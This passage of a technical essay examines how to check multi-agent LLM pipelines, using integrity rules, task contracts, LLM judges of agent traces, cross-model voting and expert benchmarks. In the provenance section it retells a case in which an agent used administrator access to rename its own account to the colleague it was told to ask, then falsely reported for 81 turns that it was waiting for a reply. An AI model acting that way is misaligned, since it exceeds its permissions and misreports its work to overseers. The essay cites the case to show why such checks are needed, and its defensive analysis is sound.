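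An integrity check catches only errors that break a rule someone has written. In one of Elina's demonstrations, an agent gives a customer a 40% discount although the contract allows 10%. The invoice adds up, so it passes a check of totals, and only a comparison with the contract limit exposes the error. Range checks similarly miss errors that fall within the range. A limit based on past sales would have stopped the manufacturer's forecast of 105,000 units, which should have been 10,500, but probably not a mistaken forecast of 12,000.

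A check also depends on which fields the record includes. The rule that an accident can't come after its own repair would have stopped the insurer's mistaken payment only if the record had a field for the date of the garage's invoice. If the extraction agent leaves that date out, no later rule can use it.

When a stage produces code, an automated check can run it. Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026), an opinion piece by an engineer who helps customers modernise old business software, ranks such checks by what they prove. Compiling proves only that the code can run. Unit tests prove that it is correct for the cases someone thought to test, and a comparison on representative data extends this to the kinds of input in the sample. Running the old and new systems side by side shows that they agree on the current workload. If an agent writes its own tests, it may build the same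 misunderstanding into the tests and the code.

The article recommends turning written output into something with a definite result. Its author describes customers who skim a 2,500-word description of an old program and say that it looks good. The author thinks that asking an expert to confirm or correct each business rule in the document takes about as long and produces a list that someone can act on.

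### Sources, and the state of the world

A provenance rule requires a source for every stored claim, and parts of it are easy to automate. In Afoud and Wu's *VReAct* (2026), a program tests whether an agent's answer appears anywhere in the text its tools returned. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had an agent list the requirements in a business request and attach a quotation to each. A program then deleted every entry whose quotation did not appear word for word in the request.

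This shows that a source exists, but not that it supports the claim. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, only about 70% of the entries left after the deletion matched a real requirement, although all had genuine quotations. Each request contained a withdrawn draft that looked like a rule, and an agent could quote it exactly, or quote the right sentence and turn it into the wrong rule.

Checking an agent's beliefs against its environment can catch errors of this kind. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* retells a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent had logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Looking up who had received the message would have revealed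 the problem at once.

But a check that only tested whether the chat had a user called Alex Turner would have passed, because the agent had just created one. The AI Village's empty file would also have passed a check that the mailing list existed. A re-check is therefore much stronger if it uses data the agents cannot change, or if the system also records who last changed the data. It should also run just before the action that depends on it, since a policy that was valid in the morning may no longer be valid when the payment agent runs.

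### A contract for the whole task

The checks so far can all pass while the agents work on the wrong task. A task contract guards against this by specifying the task before the work starts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* defines the contract as the outcome that counts as success, the conditions that must hold throughout, the actions that agents may take, and a budget. The agent that renamed its account broke such a contract, because its task did not authorize it to edit the user directory.

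The contract has to come first because otherwise each agent works from the previous agent's version of the task. A garbled instruction from a manager agent is easier to spot if every stage compares its work with the original request. An organisation can impose one contract on all stages only if it controls all the agents, as in Reid and colleagues' example of an internal claims pipeline.

Chen and colleagues tested how much such a contract helps. They used 48 invented tasks from areas such as IT access and finance approval. In each task, a user asks for three settings and states two binding requirements, some preferences and some irrelevant background. One agent reads the request and writes a handoff, two others each propose values for some of the settings, and a final agent combines the proposals into a decision. Every prompt starts with the same description of formats, so the versions of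 the system differ only in the handoff and in how the decision is checked.

In the simplest version, the handoff is free text, and in the next, JSON, a standard format with named fields. In the contract version, the first agent writes each requirement as a quotation plus a rule that a program can test, such as a limit on the sum of two settings. If the final decision breaks a rule, the last agent gets one more attempt, and if that also fails, the system returns no decision. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in runs without an attacker.

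| Handoff and check | Right decision | Wrong decision | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, no check | 18 | 30 | 0 |
| JSON, no check | 21 | 27 | 0 |
| JSON, checked by a language model | 17 | 9 | 22 |
| Requirement list, checked by a program | 23 | 7 | 18 |
| The same list with a digital signature | 21 | 7 | 20 |
| Signed list that the researchers filled in correctly | 29 | 0 | 19 |

Structuring the handoff made little difference, with three fewer wrong decisions in 48 tasks. Checking the decision removed most of the wrong ones, but mainly by turning them into refusals. The program-checked list led to 20 fewer wrong decisions than plain JSON, but only two more right ones. A refusal is much better than an error when a payment can't be reversed, but for a routine request it may just pass the work back to a person.

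When the researchers supplied a correct list (last row), there were no wrong decisions, so the seven remaining failures came from requirements that the first agent had missed or misread. The digital signature made no difference to wrong decisions because it protects the list against changes between agents, and nobody tried to change the list in these runs.

The benefit also depends on the model. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, plain JSON led to one wrong decision in 36 tasks and the signed list to four. With Google's gemma-4-12b, the figures were three and six. These differences are too small to mean much, but gpt-oss-20b also made 12 fewer right decisions with the unsigned list than with JSON. If a model already handles the plain request well, a badly written rule may hurt it more than a check helps. Stricter tests of the list itself were no easy solution, because in a later analysis they rejected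 46% of harmless requests with Qwen3-8B, 22% with gemma and 11% with gpt-oss.

### What checks do for ten stages

In the ten-stage pipeline where each stage errs 5% of the time, about 60% of runs succeed. Let $e$ be the error rate of a stage, $c$ the share of errors that a check catches, and $g$ the share of caught errors that the pipeline repairs. If no later stage corrects anything and the checks never reject correct work, the chance that all $n$ stages end up right is

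$$\bigl(1 - e(1 - cg)\bigr)^n.$$

If a check catches 80% of errors and every caught error is repaired, each stage's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, and about 90% of ten-stage runs succeed ($0.99^{10}$). If repair works 95% of the time, the error rate is 1.2% and about 89% of runs succeed. The table assumes that the pipeline checks every repair and stops if the repair has failed.

| Checks and repair | Right result | Stops | Wrong result |
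|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Catch 80%, repair all | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Catch 80%, repair 95% | 89% | 2% | 9% |
| Catch 80%, repair 10% | 62% | 31% | 7% |
| Catch 80% at nine stages and none at the tenth, repair all | 87% | 0% | 13% |

The row with 10% repair resembles the experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which the number of right decisions rose by about one for every ten fewer wrong decisions. Such a pipeline rarely delivers a wrong result, but it delivers barely more right results than a pipeline without checks.

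The last row shows what happens if the check can't detect one stage's errors. In the insurer's pipeline, this could be the extraction stage, if nobody compares the record with the customer's papers. That stage then produces more than a third of the remaining errors, and even perfect checks at the other nine could not raise success above 95%. An average catch rate can hide this problem. A check that catches every error at eight stages and none at the other two also catches 80% overall and leaves about 90% of runs correct, but every error it misses comes from those two stages. Adding a different kind of check at those stages would then be better than improving the existing one.

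### Why check early?

An error becomes harder to undo with each stage it passes through, as in the manufacturer's pipeline, and some consequences, such as a payment, may be impossible to undo.

*The Hallucination Snowball* measured how the timing of checks affected errors in a four-agent financial pipeline built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers planted 346 wrong figures in the first agent's output. Without checks, 60.7% were still in the final report. A program that compared figures with reference values lowered that share to 58.4% when it ran only at the end, and to 16.2% when it ran after every handoff. The check after the first agent flagged 75.4% of the planted errors by itself, and all three handoff checks together flagged 76.9%.

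This comparison exaggerates the importance of timing. The check at the end could detect errors but not correct them, so it could hardly have reduced the number that survived. It might have found many of them, though. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o-mini agents, a similar program recognised 67% of the planted errors in the final text, compared with 92% in the first agent's output. A fairer test would have allowed the final check to send the report back.

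The late checks may also be better than they appear. The check before the last agent flagged 10.7% of all 346 planted errors, but only about a quarter of those errors were still in the text by then. It therefore caught roughly 44% of the remaining errors, compared with 78% for the first check on the same basis. Checking early still seems right, though the catch rate falls less steeply than in the published figures.

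Only one of the program's 266 interventions rejected a correct figure, but the program had reference values to check against, and few real pipelines have a trusted value for every number. An insurer that already had those values would have little need for the extraction agent. The planted errors were also large, with amounts off by 15% to 40%, and the program would probably miss smaller ones more often. In 87 of the 266 interventions, the next agent dropped the false figure without putting in the right one. This helps explain why the reports scored 3.93 out of 5 for internal consistency, compared with 4.44 when they were checked only at the end.

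### When the check itself is wrong

The arithmetic above leaves out false alarms, and Elina's experiment shows how much they can matter. The experiment included 522 trials of six simulated workflows, each with 6 to 15 agents using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. In each trial, the checks were switched off, could only give warnings, or could stop the work. The first version of the paper reported that the checks improved results in all six workflows. A later audit found that three of the scoring programs had given full marks to any early stop, even if the work so far was correct.

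Elina then read all 94 cases where the checks had stopped a run. In 58 cases they had caught a real defect, including 13 that nobody had planted, and in one they had correctly passed on an undecidable claim. The other 35 (37%) were false alarms. Most came from a check that required a source for each claim but looked in only one place in the record, so it missed sources the agents had supplied elsewhere. Other checks treated "no known allergies" as a missing answer, or rejected a correct refusal to pay because the expected payout was above zero.

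If a false alarm counts as failed work, the pipelines with checks scored lower than those without in four of the six workflows, with the largest drop, 61%, in hospital triage. Among runs without false alarms, the checks raised the score by 8% to 29% in five workflows and made almost no difference in software development, where agents kept going back to the original specification anyway. This second comparison is too generous to the checks because it leaves out their mistakes. Counting false alarms as failures is harsher on the checks if a person can release a wrongly stopped run within minutes.

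Elina's company built the system and keeps its inner workings secret, so outsiders cannot fully reproduce the results. The company has since corrected the faulty rules but has tested the corrected versions only on saved outputs. The mistakes seem typical of rules written for data the writer has not yet seen. Elina recommends starting with warnings only, so that an organisation can see what a rule would have stopped before it stops anything.

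Afoud and Wu found a different benefit in a much smaller experiment, which compared five versions of a question-answering agent built on a model with eight billion parameters. The two versions without checks answered none of ten questions and ran until they reached a limit on steps or tokens. The best version with checks answered eight and declined the other two. Simple programs made eight of the nine corrections, and a language model made the other. But the study had only 47 runs on five distinct questions, and the checked versions also had rules for controlling the agent's loop, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the checks.

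### A planner, an executor and a critic

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) reports much larger gains from structured handoffs. A planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor works on the question with access to the planner's answer, and a critic reviews both. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude model that the paper inconsistently names as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. Barrak tested eight arrangements of these models on three benchmarks: 127 programming questions (PythonIO), 283 logic questions (LogiQA) and 263 questions from standardised exams (AGIEval).

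In the "simple" pipeline, each agent passes its answer to the next. In the "accountable" one, agents hand off their answers in a fixed format, and the system records the answer at each stage. According to the paper's tables, accuracy rose in 17 of the 24 comparisons, by up to 36 percentage points. It stayed the same in two and fell in five, by at most 2.3 points. The accountable pipelines cost about two to three times as much as a single model.

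The handoff probably did not produce the largest gains. The table shows accuracy for pipelines that use one model in all three roles. The planner column covers every accountable pipeline in which that model ran first.

| Benchmark and model | Alone | Simple pipeline | Accountable pipeline, planner only | Accountable pipeline, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PythonIO, GPT-4o | 69% | 73% | 89% | 89% |
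| PythonIO, Claude | 54% | 61% | 96% | 98% |
| PythonIO, Gemini | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| AGIEval, GPT-4o | 44% | 57% | 60% | 77% |
| AGIEval, Claude | 58% | 89% | 87% | 90% |
| AGIEval, Gemini | 92% | 92% | 93% | 94% |

Claude made the 36-point gain on PythonIO, rising from 61% to 98%. But as a planner, Claude already answered 96% of these questions correctly before any handoff. The gain most likely came from better prompts or a clearer answer format in the accountable version. Barrak did not test these separately from the handoff. When Chen and colleagues kept the common instructions the same, moving from free text to JSON prevented only three wrong decisions in 48.

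The later stages seem to have helped GPT-4o on AGIEval, where accuracy rose from about 60% after the planner to 77% at the end. Gemini, the best single model, gained much less. Three copies of Gemini in the accountable pipeline answered three more questions correctly than Gemini alone on AGIEval, two more on LogiQA and the same number on PythonIO.

Barrak also measured how often a stage repaired the previous stage's wrong answer and how often it did harm by making a right answer wrong. Claude as executor had the highest repair rate, 10.0%, and a harm rate of only 0.25%. As critic, it had the highest harm rate in the study, 1.9%. GPT-4o had the highest repair rate among critics, 5.2%, with a harm rate of 0.9%.

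These rates are weaker evidence of how good the models are than they seem. They appear to be shares of all questions, not of the wrong answers that a stage received, so a stage with few errors to repair gets a low rate however good it is. Claude sometimes worked as executor after GPT-4o, the weakest planner, while Gemini as executor always followed Claude or another copy of itself. The paper presents the rates as totals across the benchmarks, but they work out to whole numbers of questions only if they come from AGIEval alone.

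Barrak could identify repairs and harms because the benchmarks have answer keys. A live pipeline has none, so when a critic changes an answer, nobody can tell at the time whether the change repaired the answer or spoiled it. Barrak suggests substitutes such as unit tests, agreement between repeated answers, or another agent that verifies the result. An insurer could also test the critic on old claims with known correct outcomes, and keep it only if it repairs clearly more decisions than it spoils.

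## When does review by a second model help?

A second model can also review an agent's work. Among the 95 runs described earlier, an independent judge could have reached more failures (74%) than any other control, assuming it read the evidence. In the insurer's pipeline, a second model could review the extraction agent's record in three ways.

- A judge reads only the record. It brings general knowledge and a fresh look, so it may notice an absurd repair cost, but "3 July" looks like any other date.
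- A judge reads the record together with the customer's papers. It can compare the accident date with the garage's invoice of 18 March, which the extraction agent had but did not use.
- A second agent fills in the record again without seeing the first version, and a program compares the two. The first answer can't influence the second, but if both agents read 03/07 as 3 July, their agreement seems to confirm the error.

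### Does the judge need to see the evidence?

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) compared the first two arrangements using the same model, Qwen2.5-14B, for both. A script handled requests correctly at a simulated customer support desk. A program then changed one step at a time, for example by removing the eligibility check before a refund. This produced 300 faulty runs to compare with 100 correct ones. One judge read only the customer's request and the final reply, while the other read every step and was told to check each one.

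The reply-only judge flagged 61% of the faulty runs, but also 33% of the correct ones. The step-reading judge flagged 86% of the faulty runs and none of the correct ones, though with only 100 correct runs its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%.

The 61% overstates how well the reply-only judge detects faults. In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply was identical to the one in the original correct run, so the judge couldn't tell them apart. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the correct originals just as often. Mohammadi therefore takes the share of faulty copies that a judge flags and subtracts the share of correct originals that it flags. This "paired discrimination" was 0.16 for the reply-only judge and 0.83 for the step-reading judge. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, caught 99% of the faults as a step-reading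 judge, but it also flagged every correct run, so its discrimination was about zero.

False alarms matter even more when faults are rare. If 5% of runs were faulty, only about 9% of the reply-only judge's flags would be correct.

The judge's instructions also affect how well it catches faults. When the judge saw every step but had to assess only the reply, its discrimination on the 200 hidden faults was 0.69, compared with 1.00 when it had to check each step. But the step-reading judge was poor at checking the reply. In some faulty runs, the reply included one of four sentences that made an invented promise to the customer. The judge always flagged one of these sentences and almost never flagged the other three.

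*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) separated the kinds of evidence further. Ghafouri planted 416 errors, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped laboratory check, in correct runs by agents and scripts that worked with patient records. Six open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters judged the runs. The table shows their average results when they had to examine each step. Each row adds one kind of information to the row above.

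| What the judge sees | Discrimination, final answer unchanged | Discrimination, final answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| What the record system returned | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Showing the judges what the record system had returned reduced false alarms the most. Without that data, a judge can check that an agent ordered potassium but not whether the patient needed any. Showing the judges the agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it made them worse at detecting misreported laboratory values. A plausible explanation may make a judge less likely to check the number itself. On this evidence, a pipeline should give its judge the source documents before the agent's account of them.

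Specialist training did not help either. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma, was a worse judge than the general model of the same size and the only judge to miss dangerous overdoses. Combining the judges with a rule-based checker that could read the full patient record worked best, catching 97% of the planted errors. The checker's rules cover much the same types of error that Ghafouri planted, so the combination would probably catch a smaller share of unanticipated errors.

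### Finding the mistake in a long run

The runs in both studies lasted no more than about eight rounds. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested judges on much longer runs. Human annotators marked the first mistake in real runs by agents that repaired software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. The software and terminal runs averaged about 30 steps, and some had 200.

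A judge needs to see more than the end of the trace, because the last step looked correct in about 84% of the failed software and terminal runs. Mistakes also came in clusters. In software runs, an agent's next step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. Finding the first mistake therefore helps show how much of the later work is suspect.

Six judges checked each run for mistakes and, if they found any, identified the first one. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision, recall and numbers of runs.

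| Judge | Software: faulty runs flagged | Software: correct runs flagged | Software: exact step found | Terminal: faulty runs flagged | Terminal: correct runs flagged | Terminal: exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 48% | 27% | 97% | 70% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 62% | 34% | 12% | 93% | 58% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 17% | 7% | 92% | 51% | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 55% | 22% | 98% | 80% | 32% |
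| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66% | 39% | 18% | 92% | 72% | 28% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 74% | 55% | 19% | 84% | 62% | 23% |

No judge found the exact step in even a third of the faulty runs, but they often came close. GPT-5.5 was within three steps of the first mistake in 49% of the faulty software runs, which may be good enough for a person who will read that part of the trace anyway. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a similar test, judges were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate at finding the first error on the longest quarter of runs.

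Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a failure is much easier than locating it, and they cite F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of up to 70% for software runs and 88% for terminal runs. These top scores are only about two points higher than a judge would get by flagging every run. Such a judge would score 86% on the terminal runs, because three quarters of them were faulty, and 68% on the software runs, where five of the six judges scored lower than that. The false-alarm rates are a better guide to using these judges in practice, because a pipeline that stopped at every flag from GPT-5.5 would stop more than half of its correct software runs.

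Some of the false alarms may have been reasonable. In the wider collection of 2,518 runs, 588 failed although the annotators found no single decisive mistake, and a judge would have had some reason to flag those runs. The annotators also sometimes disagreed about which step came first (kappa 0.73).

A small model with the right training may locate mistakes better than the large judges. The researchers report this result for Scout, a model with four billion parameters that they trained on labelled software and terminal runs. When they used Scout to choose among several attempts at the same task, success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 81.8% to 90.2%, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose. The benchmark has just 89 tasks, so Scout's gain amounts to seven or eight of them. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, success rose only from 75.6% to 78.0%. Choosing the best of several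 attempts is also easier than deciding whether a single result is good enough to pass on, since the best attempt may still be wrong.

The same judge can perform very differently on different kinds of work. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 32% of the faulty software runs but 92% of the faulty terminal runs. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates on one agent do not necessarily apply to another. An organisation therefore has to test its judge on a sample of its own runs that people have checked.

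It can then correct its quality figures, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) recommends after comparing a judge with human reviewers of a transaction agent in live use. If a judge flags a share $r$ of faulty runs, a share $a$ of correct runs and a share $f$ of all runs, the true share of faulty runs is

$$e = \frac{f-a}{r-a}.$$

For Mohammadi's reply-only judge, a flag rate of 34% would correspond to about 4% faulty runs. But the correction becomes unreliable if $r$ and $a$ are close. With GPT-5.5's rates on terminal runs, a two-percentage-point change in $f$ would move the estimate by about eleven percentage points.

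### What if the second model makes the same mistake?

If a second agent solves the task from scratch, comparing the two answers reveals an error only if they differ. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give the same answer. They studied more than 350 models in all, using two public sets of multiple-choice answers and one set of job applicant ratings.

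The best-known result is that two models chose the same wrong answer in about 60% of the cases where both were wrong. This figure comes from the smaller of two sets of answers, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, although Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on the risks of similar models, attributes it to all of the more than 350 models. Each question in the smaller set had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched a third of the time. In the larger set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models shared wrong answers far more often than chance would produce in both sets, but the 60% figure is partly due to the small number of options.

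Models from the same company or with the same base architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. The most capable candidates for a checker may therefore also be the most likely to repeat the worker's mistakes.

Some of the agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at questions on which all 37 of its models were marked wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 models had chosen the same option, and the test was sometimes at fault.

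The 60% also doesn't show how often the checker errs when the worker does, which a pipeline's designers need to know. Suppose the worker and the checker are each wrong 10% of the time, their errors are independent, and the checker picks at random among ten wrong answers when it errs. They then give the same wrong answer in $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$, or 0.1%, of cases. If the checker instead errs on half of the worker's errors, and the two give the same answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, the figure is $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.6$, or 3%, which is thirty times as high. The table assumes that the checker is still wrong 10% of the time overall.

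| Outcome | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 81% | 85% |
| They disagree | 18.9% | 12% |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 0.1% | 3% |

The correlated checker still exposes 70% of the worker's errors, so it is useful. But it disagrees with the worker less often, so someone who watched only the disagreement rate might prefer it. The "half" is an assumption for illustration.

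A disagreement also doesn't show which model is right. In this example, the worker and the checker are each right in the same share of the disagreements. Always accepting the second model's answer can also distort the results. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, weaker models got too much credit because they shared some of its mistakes. Stronger models got too little because they were marked down wherever they were right and the key was wrong. A weaker second solver can therefore be useful for flagging answers to check, but it should not overrule a stronger worker without further evidence.

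### Voting on a million small steps

Repeated sampling extends the idea of solving a task afresh by asking a model the same question several times and taking a vote. A striking success is MAKER, which Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) describe in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. It solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks has $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves.

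MAKER gives each move to a separate agent. The agent sees the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. The system keeps sampling answers until one has $k$ more votes than any other. Let $p$ be the chance that a single sample is right, and suppose that all wrong samples give the same answer, which is the worst case. Let $w = (1-p)/p$ be the ratio of wrong samples to right ones. The right answer then wins with probability

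$$\frac{1}{1+w^k}.$$

To see why, take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ ahead. Swapping right and wrong votes gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer $k$ ahead, which is less likely by a factor of $w^k$. For a task with $s$ steps, the chance that the voting picks the right answer at every step is the expression above raised to the power $s$.

For the ten-stage pipeline with 95% accuracy at each stage, requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes would raise the chance of success from 60% to about 99.9%, if samples were independent and a program could compare them exactly. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At an error rate of one in a thousand per step, a three-vote lead gives about a 99.9% chance of completing a million steps without an error.

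With $k=3$, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, a small model even at the time, made every move correctly. The first three votes settled the great majority of steps, but one took 18 rounds.

The method needs small steps because samples count as agreeing only if they match exactly. If an agent had to produce 500 moves at once with a 1% error rate per move, it would rarely get them all right, and two wrong answers would rarely match. Under the paper's formula, an agent that produces $m$ moves at once needs $1/p^{m-1}$ times as much compute per move to get a usable vote, where $p$ is the chance of getting each move right. In this example, the factor is about 150. Small steps also keep irrelevant earlier work out of the agent's input.

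The errors must also be mostly independent. In a trial with 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong in both of two runs. In the full task, however, when the system accepted very long answers or repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent. MAKER discarded such answers and sampled again, because they often came from a model whose reasoning had gone wrong.

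*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), another voting design, assumes that samples are independent because they use different random seeds. That assumption is risky because a model that misinterprets a question will usually misinterpret it again. Mohammadi's step-reading judge caught 84% of the faults with three votes per run, compared with 86% with a single reading.

Voting can even make such errors more common. Suppose the insurer's extraction agent misreads dates like 03/07 80% of the time and makes no other mistakes. If one claim in sixteen contains such a date, the agent's overall error rate is 5%, low enough to make voting look promising. But if voting continues until one reading leads by three votes, the wrong reading wins 98.5% of the time on these dates, and the overall error rate rises to about 6.2%. The formula helps only if the right answer is the most likely one on each input, which can't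 be determined from the average error rate.

MAKER also had advantages that most pipelines lack. The researchers supplied the strategy, and every step had one known correct answer. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested whether the system could carry out a plan, not whether it could come up with one. An insurer could use voting to copy a policy number from a clear form, but the result is little evidence that voting would help with an unusual claim, where the difficulty is knowing which clause applies.

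### Do different models make different mistakes?

If copies of one model share blind spots, mixing models helps. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Programs by the same model failed together more often than programs by different models, while changing the prompt made almost no difference. In an earlier experiment by Ron and colleagues, which *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) summarises, voting among three versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131.

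A mixed team also blocked some bad approvals in *Viva La Vida* (2026), where agents searched for a proof of an open problem in mathematics. In three of twelve cases, a Gemini verifier approved an attempt that a GPT verifier rejected. With Gemini alone, the system would have announced a solution each time. But no other verifier approved an attempt in any of the twelve cases, so the experiment can't show whether the stricter verifiers would have recognised a correct proof.

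Combining models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In the study of 224 programming problems, voting achieved less than half of the theoretical improvement, and no combination of models beat the best single one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Models that got the same question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

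Correlation is probably not the only reason the vote lost to the best model. A simple majority counts every model's vote equally, and *RAL2M* (2026) points out that several weak models with similar errors can outvote a strong one. The comparison is also slightly unfair to voting, because an organisation may not know in advance which model will be best on its questions. If it does know, it should give that model the evidence and the final decision before adding weaker voters.

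Models from different companies can still make the same errors. In the data from Kim, Garg and colleagues, one model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, although the companies had disclosed no connection between them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how models behave instead of counting providers. The insurer can do this by running both models on old claims and counting the cases where they make the same mistake. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* advises repeating the measurement whenever either model changes.

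Even a well-chosen mix of models judges the work against the instructions it receives. If those instructions don't mention date formats or earlier insurers, different models may all approve the same wrong claim. A rule that compares the accident date with the repair date doesn't depend on how a model reads the instructions, so it would probably be a more independent check than a third model.

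## How can intermediate conclusions be compared with expert benchmarks?

An expert benchmark, like a rule about dates, uses evidence from outside the models, so it may not share their blind spots. But experts have judged only past cases, and the pipeline has to decide new ones. The table shows four ways to address this problem, using the insurer's pipeline as the example.

| Design | What the experts supply | What it can flag in a claim that no expert has seen |
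|---|---|---|
| Test cases for each stage | The right output of every stage for a set of old claims, before deployment | Nothing in the claim itself, only that it belongs to a type that a stage often gets wrong |
| Known-answer cases | The right outputs for finished claims, which the insurer mixes into live work | Nothing in the claim itself, only that a stage has become less reliable |
| Expert ranges or rules | The values they would expect for each kind of damage | An estimate outside the expected range |
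| Scoring model | Ratings of many past outputs, from which a model learns to predict ratings | An output that resembles those the experts rated badly |

Known-answer cases measure the pipeline as it runs now, including any change that followed a model update, but detecting a modest change takes many cases. Suppose the insurer adds 100 known claims a month and investigates any stage that gets ten or more wrong. If a stage's true error rate is 5%, chance alone triggers an investigation in about 3% of months. If the rate doubles to 10%, the insurer investigates in only about 55% of months. The known claims also have to look like real ones without leading to real payments, and the agents must not be able to look up the old decisions. If the insurer plants errors in some of the claims, it can also measure how often later checks catch them.

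Expert ranges resemble the range checks described earlier, but a value outside an expert range is only unusual, not necessarily wrong. A repair can cost more than the experts expected, whereas a record that dates an accident after its own repair must be wrong.

A scoring model can take more into account than a table of ranges can, including the photographs and the age of the car. Scout, the small model trained on human-labelled runs, is a similar tool for traces. However, a scoring model's rating of a new kind of claim is a guess based on older kinds, and the model also learns any mistakes that the experts made consistently.

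### Scoring each stage against expert labels

Microsoft's *Hierarchical Waterfall Evaluation of Query Classification, Retrieval & Generation* (2025) describes test cases for a large company's question-answering system, in which a router agent sends each query to one or more specialist agents. For each query, experts specified the correct agents, the documents and passages those agents should find, and a reference answer. The team scored document retrieval only for queries that had reached the correct agents, so that routing errors did not lower the retrieval scores.

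The team used reports on individual errors to see which kinds of query the router got wrong. Routing accuracy rose from the 70% range to the high 80s as the team worked on the most damaging kinds. This is encouraging, but there was no comparison group. Microsoft also does not name the models, give the number of queries, or say whether the final score came from queries the team had not already studied.

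Scores of this kind can make a pipeline look better than it is, because each covers only the cases that the previous stage handled correctly. If 87% of queries reach the right agents, 90% of those lead to the right documents and 90% of those get a right answer, only about 70% of all queries succeed at all three stages. The alternative is to give each stage whatever the previous one produced, as in MedChain, a five-stage medical benchmark that appears in *ClinicalAgents* (2026). This approach shows how much errors affect later stages, while Microsoft's method is better for finding the agent to repair.

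*Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) made a more detailed comparison. It tested five models (GPT-5.2, gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2) on the stages of a systematic review, in which researchers collect every relevant study on a question. The models screened abstracts, screened full articles and extracted data, and the study scored each stage against human experts' decisions on 16,248 articles.

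Comparing extracted data is harder than comparing a yes or no, since an article may contain several records and the experts may have listed them in a different order. The researchers therefore compute a similarity between each of the model's records and each of the experts':

$$s = \sum_k w_k \, \frac{|v_k \cap \hat v_k|}{|v_k \cup \hat v_k|}.$$

Here $v_k$ and $\hat v_k$ are the experts' and the model's values for field $k$, and the weights $w_k$ add up to one. If an expert lists a bumper and a headlight as damaged and the agent lists a bumper, a headlight and a sensor, the lists share two of three parts, so that field scores two thirds. A program first pairs the records to maximize their total similarity, then counts the wrong fields.

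No model was best at every stage. Models were fairly good at recognising that an article contained a certain kind of data (average F1 of 0.72 to 0.80) but worse at filling in the fields correctly (0.61 to 0.67). An organisation that looked only at the final report would not know which step to improve.

The researchers also replaced the abstract screening stage with the experts' decisions. When gpt-oss-120b screened both abstracts and full articles, it kept 81% of the studies that the experts had included. When it started from the experts' selection of abstracts, it kept 92%. That selection contained every study on the experts' final list, so the difference suggests that the model lost roughly one relevant study in ten at the abstract stage, where no later stage could recover it. This is a good way to measure how early errors affect the final result, and the insurer could do the same by giving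 its assessment agent records that people had filled in.

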